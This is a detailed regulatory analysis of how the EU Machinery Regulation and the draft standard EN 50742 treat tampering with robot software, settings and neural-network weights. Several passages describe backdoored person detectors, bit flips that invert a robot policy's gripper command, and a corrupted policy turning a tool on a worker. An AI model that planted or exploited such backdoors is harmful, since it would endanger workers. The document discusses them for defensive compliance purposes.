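The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for meeting the essential requirements, and protect them adequately against corruption. A practical test for each file is whether a bad change to it could make the robot breach any of these requirements while everything else works as designed.

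| File | Critical? |
|---|---|
| Safety controller's program | Yes |
| Protective fields and speed limits | Yes |
| Motor controllers' firmware | Yes, if it can delay a stop or release a brake |
| Control-loop gains | Yes, if an unstable joint could hit someone before the safety controller reacts |
| Person detector's weights | Yes, if the robot slows or stops because of its output |
| Weights of a policy that controls a gripper | Yes, if a dropped load could hurt someone |

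Manufacturers could easily overlook the last row, but the policy can be critical even if a safety controller limits the arm's speed and force. Section 1.2.1 also requires that nothing the machine is holding may fall or be ejected, and three bit flips in OpenVLA were enough to invert the gripper command.

The regulation covers accidental as well as intentional corruption, including a random bit flip in a person detector's memory. Error-correcting memory or repeated hashing can therefore be part of the protection it requires.

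Backdoors planted during training are harder to classify as corruption, but section 1.2.1 separately requires that errors in the control system's logic do not lead to hazardous situations. A detector that misses everyone wearing a certain badge contains such an error, whoever put it there. A manufacturer could argue that nobody corrupted anything critical, because the weights have not changed since it signed them and the poisoned training data were never on the robot. That argument would not help much, since the requirement on logic errors would still apply.

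### Are weights software or data?

The regulation defines neither "software" nor "data", but it defines source code as the installed software written in a programming language that humans can understand. An AI model's weights are learned numbers, so they do not fit that definition. However, they determine what the robot does, just as a program does, and a model compiled for a robot's accelerator usually mixes them with program code.

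The clause on protection covers both software and data, so the question makes no difference there. It matters for duties that mention only software:

| Duty | What the text covers | Applies to weights if they are only data? |
|---|---|---|
| Protect against corruption | Software and data | Yes |
| Show what is installed | Software | No |
| Collect evidence of changes | Software and its configuration | Only if weights count as configuration |
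| Log versions for five years | Safety software | No |

If weights counted only as data, a manufacturer could every month replace the network that detects people without listing or logging the change. After an accident, an inspector could not find out which detector had been running. Recital 55 also supports treating weights as software, since it discusses machine-learning systems as one kind of "software ensuring safety functions". The safest course is to treat weights with a safety function as both software and data, which adds only a few lines to each log.

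### Showing what is installed and what has changed

The robot must identify the software it needs to operate safely and be able to provide this information at all times in an easily accessible form. A printed label would be out of date after the first update, so most robots will need to show the information on a screen or return it in response to a network query.

A version number satisfies the regulation's wording but is little help in detecting tampering, because an altered file can keep its old number. Adding a digest helps, but someone who controls the screen can display the approved digest, just as an intruder on a Universal Robots arm could display the old checksum. It would be better for the safety controller to identify its own software through a separate display or in a signed reply.

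The robot must also collect evidence of interventions in its software and of changes to the software or its configuration. This applies to legitimate changes too, so the robot must record when an integrator shrinks a protective field. The regulation does not expressly require the name of the person who made the change, but each entry should at least identify the credential used, because a log that cannot distinguish a technician from an intruder is poor evidence.

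An intruder with full control could delete log entries. To make this detectable, the robot can include the digest of the previous entry in each new one and regularly send the latest digest to a server. If anyone later rewrites the log, its digests will no longer match the server's copy.

### Foreseeable attacks and uncontrolled changes

Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand outside influences "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks". These influences include "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation.

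The regulation does not define which attempts are foreseeable, but the published ones must be a starting point. In 2027, no manufacturer can plausibly claim that it could not foresee someone trying the default password printed in the manual or extracting a shared key from a second-hand robot. An attack that needs 68 exact bit flips through Rowhammer is less clearly foreseeable. A stolen signing key falls between these cases, but keys do get stolen, so a manufacturer should at least be able to replace one.

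Section 1.2.1 explicitly mentions malicious attempts by third parties. A manufacturer might argue that recital 69 excludes break-ins because they are unlawful, and the recital describes machinery as non-compliant only under conditions of use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". But recitals only help to interpret a law and cannot override its provisions. It is less clear whether a dishonest employee is a third party. Section 1.1.9 applies either way, because it covers intentional corruption by anyone.

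Parameters must not change in an uncontrolled way if this could lead to a hazardous situation. Section 1.2.6 repeats the rule for power cuts and lost network connections, so if the power fails while a settings file is being written, the robot must not be left without a speed limit. Restoring a backup that brings back a smaller protective zone could also break the rule, even if the person restoring it meant no harm.

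The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and operators must not be able to change settings in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation. The regulation defines operators to include people who install, adjust and repair the machine. A password is therefore not enough by itself, because an authorised technician could still enter a dangerous value. ABB's fixed speed limit of 250 mm/s in manual mode is closer to what the section requires, as is a signed base file that gives the permitted range for each value a customer may change.

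### Five years of versions

Section 1.2.1 requires the robot to keep a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale. The log must cover five years from each upload. If somebody installs new safety software in June 2028 on a robot sold in March 2027, that entry must stay in the log until June 2033.

The 90-day log in Universal Robots' PolyScope X would not be enough for a robot sold under the new rules, unless the robot or another system keeps the required entries for longer.

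The log needs little storage space. If ten components each receive a weekly update and each entry takes up 500 bytes, five years of entries fill 1.3 MB. The log is harder to preserve when a technician replaces the computer that holds it. The regulation does not specify where the log must be, so a manufacturer could keep a second copy on the fleet server, or on a separate memory chip if the robot has no network connection.

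The regulation requires the control system to be designed so that the log "is enabled", which also leaves some doubt about who must preserve the entries once the owner has the robot. The log's only purpose is to show conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request. An owner who wants to use it to investigate a break-in should therefore make sure the purchase contract lets them read it too.

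### One year of safety decisions

If a machine has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and operates with varying levels of autonomy, its software-based safety systems must also be able to record data on safety-related decisions. The data must remain available for one year.

The regulation does not specify how much detail to record. Suppose a robot works 16 hours a day and its detector examines ten images a second. Keeping every image at 100 kB each would take about 21 TB a year. Keeping only a 100-byte summary of each decision, with the time, the detector's output and whether the robot slowed down, would take about 21 GB. An investigator could use the summary to see that the robot failed to detect someone, but would need the images to look for a backdoor's trigger. A reasonable compromise is to keep every summary, and the images from the seconds before each stop, collision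 or unusual result.

Images of workers are also personal data. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, points out that EU data protection law limits how long a company may keep such data, and that the Machinery Regulation does not acknowledge this limit. A manufacturer can reduce the problem by blurring faces before storing the images, but blurring could also hide a trigger such as a badge or glasses.

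Self-evolving machines must also stay within their defined task and movement space. Mahler notes that users often choose a robot's tasks and working area, and expects technical standards to settle how a manufacturer can define them in advance. A safety controller can enforce the movement space because it measures the joints' positions, but it cannot enforce the task. It would not stop an arm from cutting a hand instead of an apple, as in the knife demonstration.

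### What "adequately" means

The manufacturer first decides, as part of its risk assessment, whether its protection against tampering is adequate. Where the law requires a notified body, that body checks the decision before the robot goes on sale. A national market surveillance authority can later disagree, and a court makes the final decision.

Recital 49 requires manufacturers to judge their protection against tampering by the state of the art when the robot is built, while considering technical and economic factors. A robot built in 2032 from a 2027 design therefore has to meet the state of the art in 2032. Article 10 similarly requires manufacturers of series products to take account of changes in harmonised standards.

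The legal position is less certain when protection that was good in 2027 fails in 2040, for instance because a quantum computer can forge the robot's signatures. The robot probably complied when it was sold, but section 1.1.2 requires protective measures to aim at eliminating risk throughout the machine's foreseeable lifetime. A manufacturer that expects a robot to run for 20 years should therefore explain in its risk assessment why the signatures will stay secure that long or how it can replace them.

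Industry groups argue that the standard is unclear. *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), published by CEMA, the association of farm machinery makers, describes the cybersecurity state of the art as still developing and says that companies master the existing international standards to varying degrees. This is a fair objection for problems such as finding backdoors in robot policies, where a monitor can catch nearly every attack in one study and almost none in another. The objection is much weaker for default passwords and unsigned firmware, since MiR has shipped robots with unique passwords since 2020, and signature checks need few resources and are well understood.

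The Commission is writing a non-binding guide that should make the requirement more concrete. The machinery expert group endorsed a chapter on corruption and control systems on 5 November 2026, according to *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an article by IBF Solutions, which sells software for CE marking. The draft standard EN 50742 goes further than the guide by assigning each safety function a safety-related security level (SRSL).

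### The technical file and the source code

Before selling a robot, the manufacturer must compile the technical file described in Annex IV. It includes the risk assessment, the measure taken to meet each requirement, test results, and the steps that keep later robots in the series identical to the design. For autonomous or sensor-fed robots whose safety depends on sensor data, the file must also describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations and the data, development, testing and validation processes used. Records of who supplied the training data and how the manufacturer tested the converted weights belong in this description.

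The manufacturer must keep the file for at least ten years after selling the robot. An industrial robot may work for twenty years, so if someone investigates tampering in the fifteenth year, the manufacturer may have lawfully discarded the file.

The file also covers the source code or programming logic of the safety-related software. A national authority can obtain these with a reasoned request, but only if it needs them to check compliance. For a neural network, the code may be a few hundred lines that load the weights and run them, and the authority could learn very little from it about whether the network recognises people. Weights do not fit the definition of source code, so the authority would have to rely on Article 10, which requires the manufacturer to supply all information necessary to demonstrate conformity. That could reasonably include the weights and the test images.

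Article 49 requires authorities to keep any trade secrets in the file confidential. Private signing keys should never be in the file, because an inspector needs only the public key and a description of how the manufacturer protects the private one.

### Who checks the robot before it gets the CE mark

By attaching the CE mark, a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU law. Annex I of the regulation lists the categories of machinery that need special procedures, and robots as such are not on it. The manufacturer of an unlisted machine assesses the design itself, signs a declaration and attaches the mark, so no independent body has to check an ordinary robot arm's protection against tampering before the arm goes on sale, even if the manufacturer has followed no standard.

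Part B of the annex lists some of the parts that robots depend on, including devices that detect people, such as laser scanners, and logic units for safety functions, such as safety PLCs. Makers may assess these products themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they must involve a notified body. The minutes of the European Commission's expert group confirm that this applies when the standards leave gaps in security. A maker with a valid certificate under the old directive can obtain a supplementary one that covers only security, AI safety, or both.

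Manufacturers must use a notified body for the products in Part A, even if they follow every standard. These products include safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving", and machines with such systems built in. In a complete robot, the body assesses only the learning system. A robot does not need another assessment merely because it contains a bought-in detector that a notified body has already assessed.

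The manufacturer can choose whether the body examines the design and a sample of the product, approves and monitors the manufacturer's whole quality system, or examines every machine individually. Quality system approval is probably the most practical route for a company that releases new model weights every month, because a certificate based on the design and a sample needs further approval after each change that could affect safety.

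### Are frozen weights "self-evolving"?

Most neural networks on robots are frozen, meaning their weights change only when somebody installs new ones. The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour, so people disagree about whether a frozen person detector needs assessment by a notified body.

The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" suggests that the term does not cover a frozen network, which gives the same output for the same input however long it has been in use. Annex I also mentions both self-evolving behaviour and machine learning, and the first condition would add nothing if every trained network were self-evolving. *Control systems in the new regulation*, from the French engineering reference Techniques de l'Ingénieur, likewise treats the two as separate properties.

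Other parts of the law fit this narrow reading. Annex III requires manufacturers to assess hazards that may arise from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life, and section 1.2.1 mentions the machine's learning phase. Mahler uses "self-learning" for the same idea and compares it with an AI system's ability to adapt after deployment. The danger Mahler identifies is that a machine may learn behaviour that the original risk assessment did not cover. Mahler does not discuss frozen networks directly, but this danger hardly arises if the weights have not changed since the manufacturer tested them.

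Supporters of a broader reading judge a network by what it can do, regardless of when it learned to do it. The testing and certification company Intertek (2025) acknowledges that most deployed models have fixed parameters but argues that the regulation takes this approach. Intertek has a commercial interest in more products needing assessment, so its view deserves some caution.

The recitals give the broader reading better support. Recital 54 justifies outside assessment by citing the systems' "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity", and a frozen network can have all four. Recital 55 exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and is "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen detector meets the first condition, at least while it is in use, but arguably not the second, because it learned to recognise people from examples rather than being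 programmed to. When proposing the law, the European Commission (2022) was also concerned about whether manufacturers could fully assess the risks of machine learning, which can be difficult with frozen weights too.

The narrow reading is the more convincing one, because the recitals explain why the EU regulated self-evolving systems but do not remove the word "self-evolving" from Annex I. The reasons in recital 54 are still a good argument for testing frozen detectors carefully. The choice between the two readings affects some products more than others:

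| Product | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Robot with a network that only chooses how to grip parcels, with no safety function | Self-assessment | Self-assessment |
| Robot with a built-in frozen person detector that performs a safety function | Self-assessment | Notified body for the detector |
| The same frozen detector sold separately | Notified body unless harmonised standards cover everything relevant | Notified body |
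| Robot with a safety detector that keeps learning at work | Notified body for the detector | Notified body for the detector |

Some systems fall between frozen and self-evolving. Suppose a fleet of robots sends its camera images to a server every night, the server retrains the detector, and the robots install the new weights in the morning. Each robot's weights are frozen during the day. This looks like an ordinary series of updates if the manufacturer tests and signs every release. But if nobody approves the new weights, the system as a whole is changing its own behaviour, and calling it frozen would be misleading.

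A manufacturer that relies on the narrow reading also has to show that the weights are frozen. A signature check at every start-up and a log of each installed release are good evidence. The claim is much less convincing if any program on the robot can overwrite the weights.

The official guidance has not settled the question. According to IBF Solutions, the guide's editors had not fully agreed on the text about AI-based safety functions by October 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026), written for the AI Act, give a general method for all kinds of products and leave open whether sector-specific guidance will follow. Until the Commission decides, a manufacturer with a frozen safety detector should ask a notified body for its view before finishing the design, since a later assessment could delay the sale by months.

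### Standards and cybersecurity certificates

Article 20 lets manufacturers demonstrate compliance more simply by following a harmonised standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal. Authorities then presume that the robot meets the requirements covered by that standard, though they can still show that it does not. Standards are voluntary, so a manufacturer may choose another solution and justify it in the technical file.

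The presumption of conformity extends only to what the standard covers, so a robot may fully comply with a machine safety standard and gain no presumption about tampering. Intertek's *Why does presumption of conformity matter* (2026) explains that each listed standard will have an annex showing which requirements it covers, and that most standards do not address section 1.1.9. In August 2026, Intertek was still waiting for the first list under the new regulation. IBF Solutions reports that EN 50742, which should fill this gap, has reached its final draft.

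If the standards bodies fail to deliver a suitable standard, the Commission can publish common specifications that have the same effect. It may do this only when no listed standard covers the requirement and none is likely to appear within a reasonable time.

The Machinery Regulation as originally adopted, before *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it in July 2026, also accepts certificates from EU cybersecurity schemes under Article 20. A certificate creates a presumption of conformity with sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1, but only to the extent that it covers them. If a certificate covered only a robot's verified start-up, the manufacturer would still have to justify the protection of the robot's settings and model weights.

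The certificate must also cover the machine or related product itself. A robot maker cannot obtain the presumption for a whole robot by buying a certified security chip, because the robot's port may still be unlocked, or the robot may never use the chip to check anything. The maker can still include the chip's certificate in the technical file as evidence for that part.

### When a change makes someone else the manufacturer

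Anyone who makes a substantial modification to a robot after it is sold takes over the manufacturer's duties. Under Article 3, a change to software or hardware is a substantial modification if it meets all of several conditions. The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned the change, and it must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

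The rule is stricter for importers and distributors, who count as manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance, even if the modified product needs no new guard.

| Change | Who has the manufacturer's duties afterwards? |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer releases a security update that it planned for | Original manufacturer |
| An integrator chooses a detection threshold within the permitted range | Original manufacturer |
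| A factory installs another company's policy, which moves the arm faster near people, and has to connect a new scanner to the safety controller | The factory, if the original manufacturer did not foresee the change |
| A factory installs another company's policy that creates no new risk | Original manufacturer |
| A distributor fine-tunes a policy before reselling the robot, and compliance might suffer | The distributor |
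| A hobbyist rewrites the software of their own robot dog | Original manufacturer |

In the third row, the factory has to carry out a new conformity assessment, write a technical file and sign a declaration. It does not have to repeat tests on other machines that the change does not affect. The hobbyist is exempt whatever the change, because the regulation excludes non-professional users who modify a machine for their own use.

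Some dangerous changes do not meet the definition of a substantial modification. If a warehouse raises its robots' detection threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 so that they stop less often, the risk to people increases, but the simplest remedy is to lower the threshold again, which requires no new protective device. Under a strict reading, the warehouse has not become a manufacturer. If it keeps the higher threshold and needs a laser scanner to make the robots safe, the change is probably substantial. Either way, the warehouse remains responsible for its workers under workplace safety law, and the manufacturer should not have allowed such a value. An intruder who makes a safety program ignore its scanners would also rarely count as the new manufacturer, because the remedy is to restore the program.

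Whether an update requires a new risk assessment therefore depends on whether the manufacturer foresaw it. Under Recital 32, the risk assessment should cover software updates that the manufacturer foresees when it sells the robot. Stating that "all future updates" are foreseen should not be enough, because nobody can assess the risks of an unknown update. For a person detector, the manufacturer could define the permitted updates as new weights for the same cameras and working speeds that miss no more people than the current version in a fixed set of tests. An update that lets the robot work twice as fast would fall outside this definition, and the manufacturer would have to assess the robot again.

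The same approach works for owners who train a robot on their own recordings. If the manufacturer supplies the training tool, limits what the new policy can do and requires a test before use, the resulting weights are a planned change. If an owner bypasses the tool and overwrites the weights directly, the change is unplanned, and the other conditions determine whether it is substantial.

Official advice on these cases is still incomplete. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, a construction equipment industry report, lists substantial modification among the topics the guide's editors were working on in April 2026, but none of the four chapters the Commission had published by mid-November covers it. In the meantime, Universal Robots' instruction to treat a robot system as new after any change to a safety parameter is stricter than the law but easier to follow, because the owner does not have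 to decide whether a change is substantial before retesting the robot.

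## The draft standard EN 50742 on protection against corruption

The Machinery Regulation requires adequate protection against corruption but does not define "adequate". EN 50742 is meant to give machine builders a method for deciding how much protection each safety function needs. CENELEC, the European body for electrotechnical standards, started work on the standard in summer 2024. According to *Combating vulnerabilities with standards* (Stein and Sonnenburg, 2025), the standard should suit products from cordless screwdrivers to machine tools and lifting platforms, which helps explain why its requirements are so general.

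CENELEC published the enquiry draft, the first complete version, in December 2025, accepted comments until 27 February 2026, and then prepared a final draft. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* reports that the final vote was under way on 5 October 2026. As of early December, no result or listing in the Official Journal is known. According to the European Commission, the plan was to publish the standard in October and list it before January 2027. Even if the vote succeeds, following the standard creates no presumption of conformity until it is listed.

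CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked in January for the security requirements to be postponed to 11 December 2027, partly because the standards would arrive too late for manufacturers to use them. That complaint looks justified, as the regulation applies in less than seven weeks.

The detailed requirements are known from the enquiry draft, catalogued as CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026). The final draft may differ on any of them, so a manufacturer should check the published standard before relying on a clause.

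### From a hazard to a security level

The designer begins with an ordinary risk assessment, which lists the ways the machine could hurt someone and the safety functions that prevent this. The designer then identifies the software, data and connections that each safety function depends on. For a mobile robot's protective stop, these include the scanners' field table, the safety PLC's program and the cables between them. Under the draft, even a single wire or the power cable is a connection if it can carry information.

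The designer then assesses the threats, starting with the security context, meaning the protection that the surroundings provide, such as a locked hall or a separate network. Annex B of the draft suggests grading the "attack potential" by how exposed the machine is, how capable the attacker is, and how long the attacker has. The annex is guidance, so a manufacturer may use another method.

The designer must eliminate each vulnerability where possible, for example by disabling a debug port after development. Otherwise, the designer must mitigate it, for example by requiring a login. The designer may leave only the remaining vulnerabilities for the user to handle, with instructions in the manual. A manufacturer that ships every robot with the same default password and tells owners to change it has skipped the first two steps.

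Finally, the designer gives each safety function a safety-related security level (SRSL) that depends on the attack potential and on whether the possible injury would heal:

| Attack potential | Permanent injury or death | Injury that heals |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the safety system is completely isolated | SRSL0 | SRSL0 |
| Low | SRSL1 | SRSL1 |
| Moderate | SRSL2 | SRSL1 possible |
| Significant | SRSL3 | SRSL2 possible |
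| Critical | SRSL3 | SRSL3 |

If an intruder could change an arm's speed limit only through a service port inside a locked cabinet, the attack potential might be low, which gives SRSL1. If the manufacturer later adds remote maintenance over the internet, the speed limit probably needs SRSL3.

Few modern robots qualify for SRSL0, because a safety controller that accepts settings from a laptop has an external interface. A storage chip can fail as easily in an isolated machine as in a connected one, but SRSL0 adds no requirements against accidental corruption, so the designer has to rely on the functional safety standards for that protection.

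### What each level requires

| | SRSL1 | SRSL2 | SRSL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of users, programs and devices | Checked | Checked | Checked, and unique to each |
| Permission to make changes | Required | Required | Required, with specific privileges |
| Software and safety settings | Verified at start-up; a checksum is enough | Verified at start-up and periodically; a checksum is enough | Verified cryptographically at start-up and periodically |
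| Start-up process | Verified; a checksum is enough | Verified | Secure boot |
| Messages | Checked for changes | Checked for changes | Protected by a protocol that rejects altered and replayed messages |
| Source of new software and settings | No requirement | Verified at installation, for example by signature | Verified at installation by signature or equivalent |

All three levels also require a way to detect physical tampering, such as a seal that breaks, and increasingly strict checks on input data.

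SRSL1 accepts checksums, so it would do little against a forger who got past its login. SRSL2 blocks forged updates, but someone who writes directly to the robot's storage after installation still has only a checksum to defeat. The open USB port on Unitree's Go2 permits such writes. IBF Solutions describes secure boot as one of the standard's general protective measures, but the enquiry draft requires it only at SRSL3.

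SRSL3 also has a gap, because its examples of cryptographic verification include plain hashes as well as authentication codes. A hash stored in the same folder as the safety settings could therefore arguably meet the wording, even though it offers only weak protection.

The levels also contain no explicit rule against installing an old, correctly signed version with a known flaw. The draft mentions "rollback" under secure boot, but as something the robot may do after a failed check. The manufacturer therefore has to add a minimum security number itself.

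"Periodically" does not specify an interval, so a check could run every few seconds or once a year. The designer has to derive the interval from how soon a corrupted value could hurt someone.

### Cryptography, logs and version numbers

The draft recommends using only state-of-the-art cryptographic algorithms and refers designers to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, for information about them. Because the clause uses "should", this is not a requirement, but a manufacturer would find it hard to defend still using MD5, as Unitree did in its update packages.

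Security measures must not make the machine less safe. CENELEC's example is a cryptographic check that slows a safety function's response. If such a check adds 10 milliseconds before the robot begins to stop, a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s gets 1.6 cm closer. This extra distance is usually acceptable, but the designer must include it when calculating the protective distance.

A machine built under Approach A, the route for machine builders, must automatically record each intervention. An intervention is any action or event, legitimate or not, that changes software or data and thereby affects how the machine behaves. The requirement covers changes to safety settings, the manufacturer's built-in safety programs, safety programs written for a particular application, and the software that displays safety instructions. Calibration changes also count as interventions, but replacing a module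 with an identical spare part does not.

Each log entry must show the type of intervention and include something that puts events in order, such as a time or a restart count. The log must also record its own deletion. It does not have to record who made a change, or attempts that change nothing. Ten thousand wrong passwords followed by a correct one could therefore appear as a single ordinary change of settings. Recording failed logins takes little space and would warn the owner.

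The entry can identify new software by a version number or a checksum, and the machine does not have to keep a copy of the software. A forger can alter the software without changing either identifier, so the manufacturer should add a digest to each entry.

The machine must keep each record for at least five years and protect the log against tampering. Only an authorised procedure may delete the log, which can be stored on the machine or on a separate device. The manufacturer must explain how to read the log, and should document any binary format well enough for someone else to write a converter. This would help owners if the manufacturer no longer exists. Where digital recording is not reasonably practicable, a broken seal can serve as evidence instead.

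The draft requires version and configuration information to be available on demand in readable form, either from the machine or through an external tool such as a laptop or phone app. It does not require the safety controller to sign this information, so a compromised main computer could falsify it.

### The alternative based on IEC 62443

Approach B is for manufacturers that already use IEC 62443, a series of international standards on the security of industrial control systems. The series has its own security levels, which describe what a system should withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations, level 2 deliberate attacks by simple means, level 3 sophisticated attacks by people who know industrial systems, and level 4 similar attacks with extensive resources.

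A manufacturer using Approach B must follow the series' rules for secure development (part 4-1) and selected requirements for complete systems (part 3-3) and components (part 4-2). For safety functions, the draft sets level 2 for identification, control of use, system integrity and availability. It sets level 1 for separating networks and responding to events, and no level for confidentiality.

Approach B's levels are the same for every machine. An isolated packaging machine needs level 2 under Approach B, but only SRSL0 under Approach A, which adds no protective measures. A robot connected to the internet also needs level 2 under Approach B, but SRSL3 under Approach A. The numbers on the two scales are not equivalent, and level 2 already includes an authenticity check on a component's start-up software. But a manufacturer that finds SRSL3 expensive has an incentive to check whether Approach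 B would cost less, and the draft allows it to choose. If it chooses Approach B, its threat assessment should at least explain why protection against simple attacks is enough for a robot that anyone on the internet can try to reach.

Approach B is stricter in other ways. It covers availability, which the SRSL requirements leave out. An intruder who floods a robot's network could delay a command to slow down, although a well-designed safety network stops the robot when expected messages don't arrive. Approach B also applies to components that perform both safety and ordinary functions, such as a motor controller that both moves and stops the arm.

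A component may not have to meet a requirement itself if the rest of the machine compensates. For example, if a motor drive cannot check who wrote its firmware, its maker must say so in the instructions. The robot maker could then put the drive behind a well-protected controller that checks the firmware first.

### The loading crane

Annex C explains how to model threats and takes up 37 of the enquiry draft's 67 pages. IBF Solutions reports that the annex's examples include a packaging machine and a radio-controlled loading crane, and that they show how a machine's surroundings, the possible access to it and the way people use it affect the protection it needs. More examples are being prepared for later versions.

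The crane is the more useful example for a robot maker, because many robots also receive commands by radio. Its operator typically stands beside a lorry with a remote control, perhaps on a building site or in a street. A stranger can come within radio range, so the crane is more exposed than a packaging machine in a closed factory. The attacker's window lasts as long as the crane is working. If recording and replaying its radio messages takes little skill, the attack potential is at least significant. A falling load can kill, so the function that prevents unintended movement would need SRSL3. (This grading is an illustration and does not use CENELEC's figures.)

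At SRSL1 or SRSL2, the crane's receiver has to check only that nobody has altered a message. A recorded command to lower the load would pass if replayed, because it is an exact copy of a genuine one. At SRSL3, the receiver must reject the replayed command, for instance by requiring each message to contain a higher number than the last. The same applies to commands from a wireless teach pendant or from a fleet server to a mobile robot.

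### "Vulnerabilities cannot create new hazards"

This sentence appears in the draft's introduction and again among its requirements. The reasoning is that a moving arm can crush someone whether its software is correct, faulty or hacked. The ordinary risk assessment already lists crushing as a hazard, so the security work only needs to keep the protective measures effective.

This division of labour is sensible for a caged arm that repeats one program. The assessor assumes that the arm could hit anything within reach, and software cannot make the arm longer or its motors more powerful.

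The sentence is harder to justify for a robot with a learned policy. Suppose a robot sorts parcels beside a packing table, and its assessor lists crushing, impact and falling parcels as hazards. Somebody leaves a box cutter on the table. Under the genuine policy, the robot ignores the cutter, but under a corrupted one, the robot picks it up and swings it towards a worker. The assessor didn't list cutting, so no safety function guards against it and no SRSL applies.

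The sentence is true if a hazard means anything the robot's body could physically do. On that reading, the gripper could always hold a blade, so the hazard existed all along and the assessor missed it. But assessors normally work from the intended task and foreseeable misuse, and a general-purpose arm in a kitchen could do thousands of harmful things with the objects around it. The sentence is therefore risky as an instruction, because it encourages designers to treat the hazard list as finished before they consider what an attacker could make the policy do.

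A manufacturer can deal with this by repeating the hazard analysis after the threat assessment, this time assuming that the policy may command any movement the hardware permits. For the parcel robot, the second analysis would reveal the danger of loose tools within reach. The manufacturer could then specify a gripper that cannot hold a thin handle, or a fixed cover over the tool tray.

SRSLs also belong to safety functions, and a policy that controls a gripper usually isn't one. Its weights can still count as critical data, which the draft defines as data whose manipulation can increase a hazard, but the designer has no level to determine how strongly to protect them. The manufacturer could define "do not release the load above a person" as a safety function. It would then have to give that function an SRSL and either protect the policy accordingly or, preferably, have a separate controller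 lock the gripper.

### Can anyone predict an attack?

The draft also states that nobody can predict the probability of a malicious attempt, so the likelihood of being a target "shall not be relevant for the threat assessment". Yet the SRSL must reflect "the likelihood of a successful threat exploitation", so at first sight the designer has to estimate something the draft calls unpredictable.

The two clauses fit together if the probability of a successful attack has two parts:

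P(successful attack) = P(attempt) × P(success, if someone tries)

Under the draft, the designer grades how likely an attempted attack is to succeed and ignores how likely an attempt is. Suppose two factories use the same robot, and an attempt has a 20% chance of success. If the yearly chance of an attempt is 50% at a weapons factory and 1% at a bakery, the yearly chance of a successful attack is 10% at the weapons factory and 0.2% at the bakery. Both robots get the same grade because an attempt is equally likely to succeed at either factory.

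This is a good rule for a product sold to thousands of customers. The manufacturer does not know who will buy the robot, and an attacker who has worked out how to break into one model can try every robot of that model. Under the rule, manufacturers also cannot argue that nobody would bother to attack a warehouse cart. The drawback is that they cannot concentrate their spending on the customers most likely to be attacked.

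Two passages in the draft make this reading harder to support. The SRSL descriptions refer to the likelihood of an attack "occurring", which sounds like the factor that the designer is supposed to ignore. The introduction adds that the risk "can only be assessed in terms of its impact on functional safety". Taken literally, that means the designer should assess only the severity of the harm and has no reason to grade attackers. CENELEC could fix both passages by referring to the likelihood that an attempt would succeed.

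The draft can also be reconciled with the regulation's phrase "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts", because a manufacturer can foresee that someone will try a default password without knowing how often.

### Attackers who use AI

Attacks by people using AI agents increased sharply in late 2026. This does not show that anyone is targeting robots, but a designer following the draft has to disregard that question and consider whether an attempted attack has become more likely to succeed.

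Attacker capability is the grade most likely to be out of date. A designer in 2024 might have assumed that extracting a shared key from a robot's firmware would take a specialist several weeks. If an AI agent can guide a less experienced person through the work, the designer can no longer rely on specialists being scarce. The window of opportunity changes too, because a contractor with one hour at a service port can do more if the agent prepares the attack beforehand.

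Exposure changes least, because an AI agent cannot send commands to a safety controller that has no network connection, or turn a physical key switch. For a robot that may work for 20 years, the designer should therefore assume a capable attacker from the start and accept a lower SRSL only where limited access justifies it. If the attack potential against a function rises from "moderate" to "significant" and the possible injury is permanent, the function moves from SRSL2 to SRSL3, which means adding secure boot and replacing its checksums with cryptographic checks.

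Moving from SRSL2 to SRSL3 after the sale is difficult if the robot's chip has no protected storage for a key. A manufacturer that expects to need SRSL3 later should choose suitable hardware now, even if SRSL2 is enough for the first version.

### Where a neural network's weights fit

The enquiry draft's requirements apply to software and data that could influence safety. They do not mention weights or machine learning, but their scope is broad enough to include a person detector's weights. If the manufacturer supplies the detector and users are not supposed to modify it, it fits the draft's definition of safety-related embedded software. The robot would then have to verify the source of new weights at installation (at SRSL2 and above) and check the weights periodically during operation.

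The draft does not specify whether the periodic check should read the weights from disk or from working memory, so a manufacturer could comply without checking the copy in memory for bit flips.

The draft covers backdoors planted during training less well. Its scope includes development, but it defines corruption as an accidental or illegitimate modification of machinery data, and weights poisoned before signing would pass every check in the table. A manufacturer that follows EN 50742 completely therefore still needs separate evidence about its training data and tests.

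### Standards made for robots

EN 50742 applies to machines in general. Robots also have their own safety standards, which specify what the safety functions must do. ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and one for the complete installation. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements, but only where security affects robot safety. The United States adopted it as R15.06-2025, so a manufacturer that sells the same robot in Europe and the United States can base its safety design on largely the same text.

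Neither standard uses SRSLs. A designer could take a safety function and its performance level from ISO 10218 and then use EN 50742 to decide how strongly to protect it. The performance level covers dangerous hardware failures, while the SRSL covers changes to the program and settings. The two ratings are independent, so a speed limit at performance level d could need only SRSL1 on an arm whose service port is in a locked cabinet, but SRSL3 on the same arm with remote maintenance.

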